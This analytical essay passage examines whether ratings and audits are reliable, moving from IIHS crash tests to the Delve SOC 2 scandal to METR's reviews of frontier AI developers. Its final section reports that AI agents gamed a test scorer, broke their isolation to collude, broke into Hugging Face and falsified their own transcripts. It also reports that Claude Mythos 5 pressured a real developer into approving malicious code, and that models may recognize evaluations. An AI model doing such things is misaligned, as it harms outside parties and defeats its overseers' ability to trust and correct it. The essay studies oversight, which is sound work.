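IIHS staff wrote all these studies, but two economists with no stake in the ratings reached a partly similar conclusion. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, Harless and Hoffer (2007) compared vehicles from the same line that had different ratings, since their buyers are likely to be similar. The IIHS frontal test predicted deaths in cars but not in trucks. Trucks with the worst rating had lower death rates on average than those with the best, according to a university press release, *Study Says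 Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007). The economists urged caution because IIHS had tested few vehicle lines more than once by then. The evidence that the ratings are informative is strong for cars, but the early evidence for trucks is weak.

### Did the tests make cars safer?

Carmakers' results improved quickly once each test began. In 2003, 17% of the vehicles in the side test earned a good rating, and by 2010 every vehicle tested did. But regulators were also tightening their rules, and carmakers had promised to install side airbags, so some of this improvement would have happened anyway.

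The best independent evidence that the ratings led carmakers to build safer cars comes from the timing of redesigns. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) examined head-on collisions in the United States from 1991 to 2011. Carmakers knew the first IIHS test was coming and may have timed redesigns around it, so the study used the year each model was due for a redesign under its usual cycle. Among cars redesigned before 1995, newer designs were no safer than older ones. After 1995, drivers' risk of death fell with each later redesign year.

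That pattern is hard to explain by selection, although another change in car design that began around 1995 could also have contributed. The size of the benefit is less certain. The 2014 version valued it at more than $500 per vehicle, while the published version, *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022), gives a lower bound of $3,000 per vehicle and 1,650 fewer deaths a year.

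IIHS's own estimate is similar. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, calculate that the tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, or about 1,860 a year. Their method asks how many people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen:

lives saved = D × E × (g − g₀) / (1 − E × g)

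Here D is the number of deaths in a year, E is the fraction by which the death rate is lower in good-rated cars than in others, g is the share of cars with a good rating that year, and g₀ is the share at the start. Suppose 600 people die in a year, good-rated cars halve the death rate, and their share has risen from 20% to 80%. The formula gives 300 lives saved. If government rules and competition alone would have raised the share to 50%, only 150 of those lives were saved because of the tests.

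Schumacher and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing only cars with similar safety equipment, such as side airbags, once federal rules on that equipment were final. They also argue that most federal tests and rules came too early or too late to explain the improvements. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has declined to attribute a specific number of lives saved to the IIHS tests, because so many other improvements happened at the same time. The 48,352 figure is better read as a rough estimate that depends on giving IIHS most of the credit.

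IIHS also advertises a nearly 900-fold return, dividing $538 billion in benefits by the $600 million that insurers contributed. That figure leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger structures, which is probably the largest cost.

Carmakers have a sales incentive to respond to the ratings. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, studied new vehicle sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019 and found that an IIHS award raised demand for a model by about 11%. IIHS changes its award requirements almost every year, so a car can gain or lose an award without any change in its test results. Duong and Scott used those changes to separate the award's effect from the car's quality. Some of the increase in demand may come from the advertising that follows an award.

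### Strengthening only the side under test

In 2012, IIHS introduced the small overlap test, which simulates a car's front left corner hitting another car, a tree or a pole. Thirteen carmakers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of those earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016).

IIHS at first ran its small overlap crash test only on the driver's side, because cars always have a driver but often have no front passenger. It then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

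Carmakers did make the driver's side safer, so they were not cheating the way PIP cheated its auditors. But the rating had become a worse guide to the safety of the whole car, because carmakers knew exactly which part IIHS would test.

Mays reports in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that IIHS considered choosing at random which side of each car to test, as it did in its roof test. This would have needed no extra crashes, and a carmaker that strengthened only one side would have had a 50% chance of being caught. IIHS instead added a passenger-side test in 2017. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result on that test to win the top award (Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). Most cars now earn good ratings on both sides, and IIHS has combined the two tests into one rating.

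The first frontal test had a dummy only in the driver's seat, and protection improved faster in the front than in the back, so IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver in 2022. It also made the side test more severe in 2021, after almost all cars had earned good ratings but people were still dying in faster side crashes. A test can improve safety for years, but the tester has to keep studying the deaths that still occur and update the test to address them.

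The frontal ratings don't account for a car's weight, although the heavier of two equally rated cars usually protects its occupants better. Heavier cars also put people in other vehicles at greater risk. Duong and Scott estimate that including weight in the ratings would lead buyers to choose heavier vehicles, so a rating that more accurately reflected the buyer's own safety could make roads more dangerous for everyone else.

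### Ratings of partly automated driving

Partial automation controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2024, two years later than planned, IIHS began rating the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive. To earn a good rating, a system must check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. If the driver fails either check, the system must give increasingly urgent alerts and then start an emergency procedure.

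In its first ratings of partial driving automation safeguards, IIHS rated 14 systems from nine brands. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one, Teammate on the Lexus LS, acceptable, and none earned a good rating (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024)). At least one system did well in each category, so IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the fixes were readily available and that some might need only a software update (PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024)).

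It is unclear whether carmakers have since improved their safeguards. IIHS (2025) left the safeguard ratings out of its October overview of the program, and no published study appears to link them to crash rates. The crash tests were more directly related to harm, since a cabin that collapses in the laboratory will probably collapse on the road too. The safeguard ratings depend also on the assumption that better alerts keep drivers attentive enough to avoid crashes. This is plausible, but if it is wrong, a carmaker could earn a good rating without preventing any crashes.

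General evidence on driver assistance can't settle the question. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) found that driver-assistance systems reduced Texas motorists' accident risk by 11% to 14%. But driver assistance also includes features such as automatic emergency braking, which doesn't take over the driving. Harkey said in 2024 that there was "little evidence" that partial automation itself makes driving safer.

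### What AI products lack

The crash ratings had several advantages that few AI products share, starting with good data on harm. The federal census covers every fatal crash on US public roads, and a car's identification number shows its model. Teoh and Lund found a clear pattern with only 357 driver deaths, but they also needed to know how many drivers had been in similar crashes. Nobody keeps a comparable count of injuries from chatbots, let alone of the conversations in which a dangerous answer could have led to one.

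A car's structure also stays the same for years, so IIHS can carry a rating over until the next redesign. It asks carmakers about changes every year and checks their answers against public sources. AI models change much faster, so by the time researchers had enough data to test a rating, the rated version might no longer be on sale.

Car insurers fund crash tests because they pay when a crash injures someone. An AI toy that reveals a child's name or pressures the child to keep playing usually doesn't lead to an insurance claim, so insurers don't save money by preventing these harms. Some insurers now link coverage to certificates for AI agents, but they have a financial reason to demand protection only against losses they cover.

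Finally, a crash test resembles a real crash much more closely than a few scripted questions resemble a child's months of conversation with a toy. A company could also train its chatbot to answer those questions safely without making it safer in general. An organization that rates AI products could reduce this problem by drawing new questions at random for each test. IIHS considered choosing the side of the car at random for the same reason.

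Among AI products, software that looks for tumors is a promising candidate for insurer-run ratings like those for cars. Testers can use scans from patients whose diagnoses later became clear, hospitals can record what the software misses, and malpractice insurers may have to pay for some of those errors.

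## Security and AI management certificates bought by companies

A company that buys software from another company rarely sees safety test results for the product. It usually asks the seller for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, which cover how the seller runs its business. In March 2026 an anonymous critic published an analysis of hundreds of leaked draft SOC 2 reports from Delve, a startup that prepares companies for audits, and found that almost all of them contained the same text. Delve denies that it faked anything, but the case shows that a buyer can tell little from the certificate alone.

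### What business buyers are shown

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a firm's own controls, such as how the firm limits access to customers' data. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the rules, and the firm hires and pays the accountant. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, stresses that even a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security. (Chio runs a company that helps businesses check their suppliers.)

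The firm writes much of the report, including a description of its systems, a list of its controls and a signed statement that the description is accurate. The accountant must design the tests, record the results and write the opinion. A buyer who reads only the opinion may therefore miss a danger that the firm left out of its description.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, decide who is responsible for them and keep improving how it manages them.

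| Document | What the assessor examines | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the listed controls worked over a set period | Whether the product is safe in ways the controls don't cover |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How the company manages security risks | Whether an attacker could break into the product |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI risks | How often the model gives a wrong or dangerous answer |

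An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its chatbot, but doesn't have to test the chatbot to do so. The company could keep a careful list of risks, train its staff and review every complaint while the chatbot still gave a dangerous answer to one question in 20. Good management should lower that rate over time, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the company decides what rate to accept.

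### The leaked drafts

Delve, founded in 2023, raised $32 million in July 2025 on the promise that AI could cut compliance work from months to days. In December, an anonymous email told hundreds of its clients that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their confidential draft reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed to clients that the document had been public. He blamed human error and called the email's other claims false.

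A customer writing under a pseudonym then worked with other clients to analyze the files. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) searched 494 draft SOC 2 reports for sentences from a typical one. One sentence about scanning devices for threats appeared in 493 of them, as did one garbled description of cloud infrastructure. A sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492.

Shared descriptions are weak evidence of fraud, because small software companies often use similar systems and a template saves time. The shared test results are harder to explain. Of the drafts, 259 were for Type II reports, and according to DeepDelver every one of them stated that during the period under review:

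- the client had no security incidents
- no key employee's role changed significantly
- no customer left

According to each draft, the related controls could not be tested because no relevant event had occurred. All 259 drafts also listed cyber insurance as a control but gave a result about cyber incidents rather than insurance, with the same word missing each time.

Suppose each client had a 90% chance of going the whole period without a significant change in anyone's role, which is generous for startups. The chance that all 259 did so would be 0.9 to the power of 259, or about one in 700 billion. Whoever wrote that result almost certainly didn't base it on a separate review of each client.

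DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained test results and the accountant's favorable opinion, although the client had not yet supplied a company description or a signature. The drafts carried the license number of an audit firm, Accorp, and were ready for signing.

However, all of these files were drafts, and the final reports could still be honest if accountants later tested each client and replaced the standard results with real ones. DeepDelver alleges that Accorp and other firms signed the template largely unchanged. The best way to settle this would be to compare the signed reports with the drafts, and then ask the accountants for their test records.

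### Who chose the auditors, and what the clients knew

DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used either Accorp or Gradient as their auditor. It calls Delve's auditors "Indian certification mills" that operate through American shell companies. Delve says the auditors are independent, accredited firms that other compliance platforms also use, and that clients can choose their own auditor.

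An auditor's source of work is better evidence of its quality than its nationality. A garage that tests emissions may lose one customer by failing a car, but an audit firm that depends on a platform for referrals could lose hundreds of clients by being strict. The platform also needs clients to pass quickly because it promises speed.

The price should have worried buyers too. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. It eventually paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. Even if all the money had gone to the penetration test, the experts would have received only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company got an automated scan instead. Audits in Gujarat were also often so cheap that an auditor who did all the work would have lost money.

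Clients shared some of the responsibility. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and said nothing when Delve's software used those policies to answer a customer's questions. DeepDelver also says that Delve offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and published a web page listing the company's security measures before the company had done any work.

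According to DeepDelver, many large buyers checked that the SOC 2 report existed but never opened it. Others asked for the penetration test itself, and the company lost several deals while it tried to catch up. This fits Edelman's explanation of how worthless seals survive, since a weak report still helps win deals as long as enough buyers don't read it.

### Delve's defense

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says it doesn't issue audit reports. According to the company, its software collects evidence and provides a draft, and licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve also says that its templates come from auditors, that overlap between reports is normal because clients adopt the same standard controls, and that the ready-made minutes and policies are starting points for clients to edit.

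This is a reasonable explanation for identical lists of controls, but not for why a draft would already contain the finding that no customer had left.

Delve conceded more in its next statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik apologized to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, stopping any automation involved in audits, and offering free repeat audits and penetration tests. These steps suggest that Delve had found weaknesses in its audits, though a company might also offer repeat audits just to calm its customers.

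In the same statement, Kaushik blamed a cyberattack, writing that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, copied its internal data and used cherry-picked material to smear it. That may be true, and it is a reason to doubt DeepDelver's motives and the claims that rest only on DeepDelver's word. It doesn't change the wording of the drafts, which DeepDelver posted online for anyone to search.

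| Claim | Evidence | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports was public | Delve's own email to clients | Confirmed |
| Nearly all the drafts share text | The leaked files | Overlap is normal |
| Drafts contained results before any testing | The leaked files, some with the client's sections still blank | Auditors test later and issue the final reports |
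| Auditors signed reports without real tests | DeepDelver's allegation | Denied |
| Delve invented evidence for employees who had done nothing | An anonymous client's account | Delve supplies only templates |

### Investors and customers leave

The startup accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, parted ways with Delve within weeks, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Insight Partners, which led the $32 million investment, deleted posts about it and then restored the main one. Inc. reported that clients including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to other platforms.

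These reactions to Delve came much faster than the FTC's punishment of TRUSTe, but they don't show that the fraud allegations are true. Investors and customers may leave a company just because they don't want to be associated with it. The allegations were still unproven when Chio wrote about the case on May 21, and the article mentions no action by a regulator.

### A lawsuit over a certified supplier

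One of Delve's clients was LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library. In March 2026, hackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released two versions containing malicious code. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, but thousands of systems downloaded them automatically. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

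In April, two people sued Mercor, Delve and the maker of LiteLLM in a federal court in Texas on behalf of everyone affected by the breach. According to the trade site ComplianceHub.Wiki, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports, and that LiteLLM used the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications it got through Delve to assure users such as Mercor that it was secure. Four other lawsuits over the breach were filed within a week of this one, but this is the only one known to name Delve.

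The plaintiffs will probably find it hard to connect the certificates to the breach. Mercor was not a client of Delve, so the plaintiffs may need to show that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates. They may also need to show that an honest audit would have prevented the theft of the credentials. A careful auditor might have asked how LiteLLM protected the credentials, but companies with sound audits get hacked too. In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's later decision to drop Delve and seek new certification as an implicit admission. That is weak evidence, since almost any company would have done the same after such publicity.

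The case resembles Elisabeth Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland over her breast implants. In both, people who never hired or even knew of the certifier want compensation for what it allegedly missed. By its own account, Delve is further removed from those people than TÜV Rheinland was, because other firms did the auditing. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may end up paying instead.

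### How accountants check each other

US accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their work. The AICPA warned about "fast and easy" SOC reports in February 2026, before DeepDelver's article. In May it told peer reviewers what to look for, without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, because reviewers can detect identical testing only by comparing files.

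A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as audits completed unreasonably fast, may now choose several files, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm whose work falls short of professional standards may have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its completed audits.

A reviewer who compared five files would almost certainly catch a firm that used one template for every client, but would be less likely to catch one that copied results only sometimes. The reviewer needs at least two copied files to notice that they match. If the firm copied its results for one client in five, a random sample of five files would include two or more copies only 26% of the time. Choosing the fastest audits instead of random ones should improve those odds.

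Peer review also starts late. A new audit firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrolls, according to Lema, a company that sells supplier-risk software. Until then, the firm can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled before anyone has reviewed its work. A platform that changes audit firms whenever one attracts criticism, as DeepDelver accuses Delve of doing, could keep using firms that have never been reviewed.

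The AICPA can also send an expert to recheck a peer reviewer's conclusions. Unlike a back-check in Gujarat, this recheck covers only the auditor's file, so an accountant who invented convincing evidence could still pass. A second test of the client's systems could expose the invention.

### Certificates linked to lower risk

Other certificates have a better record. Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government, requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who has access, and defenses against malware. For the basic level, an organization answers a questionnaire, which a certifier checks. For the higher level, called Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests its devices. Every applicant must meet the same requirements, whereas a firm seeking a SOC 2 report has much more say over its controls.

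The British government reports that insured organizations with Cyber Essentials make far fewer claims on their cyber insurance than those without it. Claims are a good measure because they reflect actual losses, and a certifier can't reduce them by being lenient. But the certified organizations may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference certification caused. Insurers can use the certificate to set prices even if certification caused none of it.

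Workplace safety offers better evidence of improvement. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a management standard for occupational health and safety. They found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries, and that their injuries fell further after certification. The standard covers procedures, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, so a management certificate can indicate lower harm and even help reduce it.

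Two differences make this result less reassuring for AI. A factory's managers learn quickly when a worker gets hurt, while an AI company may never hear about a wrong answer that a user believed. Preventing injuries also saves an employer money because it is responsible for its injured workers, whereas many of the people AI harms don't work for the company that made it.

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have safer AI products. Until one does, the certificate is evidence that a company has organized its work on AI risks, but only indirect evidence about the safety of its products. Researchers could test this without the companies' cooperation by putting the same questions to publicly available chatbots from certified and uncertified companies, before and after certification.

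### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing records. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created the certificate and combines it with insurance. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires tests of the agent itself. Testers try to make it leak data, give harmful answers or take actions it shouldn't. The certificate lasts a year, but testers must repeat the tests at least every three months, which is much more frequent than the checks on most of the products described so far.

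The company that makes the agent pays for certification, which creates the usual pressure on the certifier to be lenient. Insurance can counter this, because the insurer pays when a certified agent causes a loss that the policy covers. Suppose an insurer charges $20,000 to cover an agent, and one weak agent in ten causes a $1 million loss. Each weak agent that passes then costs the insurer $100,000 on average, five times the premium.

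The strength of this incentive depends on who bears the loss. A business that writes the standard and sells the policy, but passes the risk to another insurer, earns its commission whether or not the agent fails. A failure would hurt the business only later, if the other insurer raised its prices or withdrew. A low limit on payouts would weaken the incentive further.

There appear to be no public figures on whether agents certified under AIUC-1 cause fewer losses than uncertified ones. If enough companies buy the insurance, claims could eventually provide those figures, as they have for Cyber Essentials. Insurers would also need claims from comparable uncertified agents, and would have to record which version of the agent caused each loss.

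### Legal defenses in Texas and Colorado

Some state laws give companies a legal reason to follow an AI risk framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as building systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company has a legal defense if it discovered its violation through certain means, such as its own testing or feedback from others. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the federal government's risk framework for generative AI or another recognized framework.

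Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, tied its defense more closely to these standards. The law concerned discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. To use the defense, a company had to find and fix the violation and comply with the federal AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable framework. Colorado postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect.

Neither defense requires a certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could help prove that a company follows a framework, but the other side could challenge a careless audit, as it could under California's SB 813. Both defenses also require the company to discover the violation, so a company that bought a certificate and then never tested its AI would have little evidence to offer in court. This makes the defenses less attractive to careless companies than COPPA's deemed compliance.

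## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A management certificate reveals little about how those models behave, and there is no agreed test that a model could pass to earn a safety seal. The closest thing to an audit is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviews developers' safety arguments, investigates incidents and publishes its findings. METR doesn't issue certificates, and a good review gives a company no legal protection.

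### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model working inside an organization might, for example, tamper with that organization's systems or decisions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

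Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the known forms of misalignment should do little harm, and that severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) evaluates Anthropic's argument without testing its models, because the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. They call the review "relatively lightweight".

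The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. That safety may not last, since the next model could be more capable even if the safeguards stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A safety seal has the same problem if safe and unsafe products receive it almost equally often. Suppose 90% of models are low-risk, and a company rates 99% of those "low" but also 80% of the high-risk ones. A "low" rating then raises the probability that a model is low-risk only from 90% to about 92%.

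The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to keep such examples private, since they might help someone evade the monitoring. But readers of the public report would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring, and they learned this only because outside reviewers had seen both versions.

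Outside review can also improve a report. METR (2026) found that a February report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, where each agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

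Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of them took part in the attack.
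- The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.
- In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record, always on a small scale.

The third finding adds to OpenAI's own account. According to The Decoder, the company had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The fourth finding is a warning for auditors, because transcripts are their main evidence of what an agent did, and some of these agents had altered their own records. PIP's auditors faced a similar problem, since the company could show them good records of a process it didn't follow.

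The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but not of whether OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a name that appeared throughout the agents' messages, referred to a phase of a project. It was an agent that helped organize the work, and a two-day inquiry would not have caught the mistake. Even with six days, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

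Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR then found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

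### What companies can remove

METR has had very different access in its recent reviews, and so have its readers.

| Review | What METR used | The company's rights before publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Transcripts, the agents' messages and six days at OpenAI | Redact non-public information | Some figures and many verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
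| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research, November 2026 | Anthropic's private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up its competitors. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions left readers unable to check much of METR's reasoning, so they had to trust METR much as buyers trust a certifier. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

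On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes terms under which Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. The terms also let METR say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are clearly better than a veto. However, METR's November reviews state that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so those reviews may have followed different terms.

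### Who pays METR

Donors fund METR. It doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, but it does accept free credits for running their models. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth, all from OpenAI.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This could be a bigger problem than the money. If related models share blind spots, the model reading the transcripts might miss the same things as the model that produced them. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be a sensible check, though OpenAI might not want a competitor's system to process its confidential data.

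In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR isn't independent. Gyges points out that credits are worth cash, and that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

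The grant is weak evidence of pressure on METR, because Anthropic's investors would have to exert it through two other organizations. The social ties are more direct. Accountants must often decline to audit people they are close to, but that rule would be hard to apply to frontier models because few people have the skills to evaluate them.

Free credits create less financial dependence than fees. A client-paid certifier needs its clients to cover salaries, but METR can't pay staff with credits, and its salaries don't depend on whether OpenAI likes a report. METR does need access to transcripts and models, though. Without them, it would have little to offer its donors or the public, and a developer can usually decide whether to invite it back.

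In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR writes that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. The pressure it describes is much like that on an auditor who wants repeat business, even though no fee is involved.

METR called Anthropic's main safety report far from adequate, which a captured reviewer would have been unlikely to do. This is evidence that the pressure hasn't silenced METR. But a reviewer that publishes honest findings can still be too cautious about what it asks to see. In the Gujarat trial, plants could neither choose nor pay their auditors, whereas AI developers still choose whether to work with METR.

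METR is also small. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. More money and better security would both help, since a reviewer with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how an attacker got into a METR system through a flaw in an app, stole its credentials and spent its model credits for three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner because its ordinary research also uses a lot of credits.

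### Why frontier models are hard to certify

To become certification, these reviews would need a standard as well as better access, and frontier developers largely set their own standards. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic would start to worry about AI speeding up AI development once progress was twice as fast as before AI began to help. Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models hadn't reached this point, though with less confidence than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

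Gujarat's auditors could compare each reading with a legal limit. Nobody can measure AI research that precisely, so a company and its reviewer can honestly disagree about whether the pace has doubled. The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes may be improvements, since early thresholds can turn out to measure the wrong thing, but a certifier couldn't rely on a standard that its client can rewrite.

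Outside reviews can also lag behind frequent model releases. METR published its review of the July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. Developers also use models internally before release, or without ever releasing them. In its August report, Anthropic said its staff already heavily used an unreleased model more capable than any it had released. Certification checks done only at a product's launch would not cover the risks from such a model.

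METR has therefore argued for reviewing the whole company at regular intervals. It tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a later report to donors, METR (2026) calls this approach much more promising for misalignment than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. The hospital accreditors similarly inspect the hospital rather than each treatment.

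A model's behavior also depends on its tools and setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

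Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate in that setting could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate could be much lower with safeguards on or without internet access. A certificate for "Claude Mythos 5" would therefore mean little unless it named the tools, permissions and safeguards the certifier tested.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether the models had improved through training or had recognized the evaluation. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

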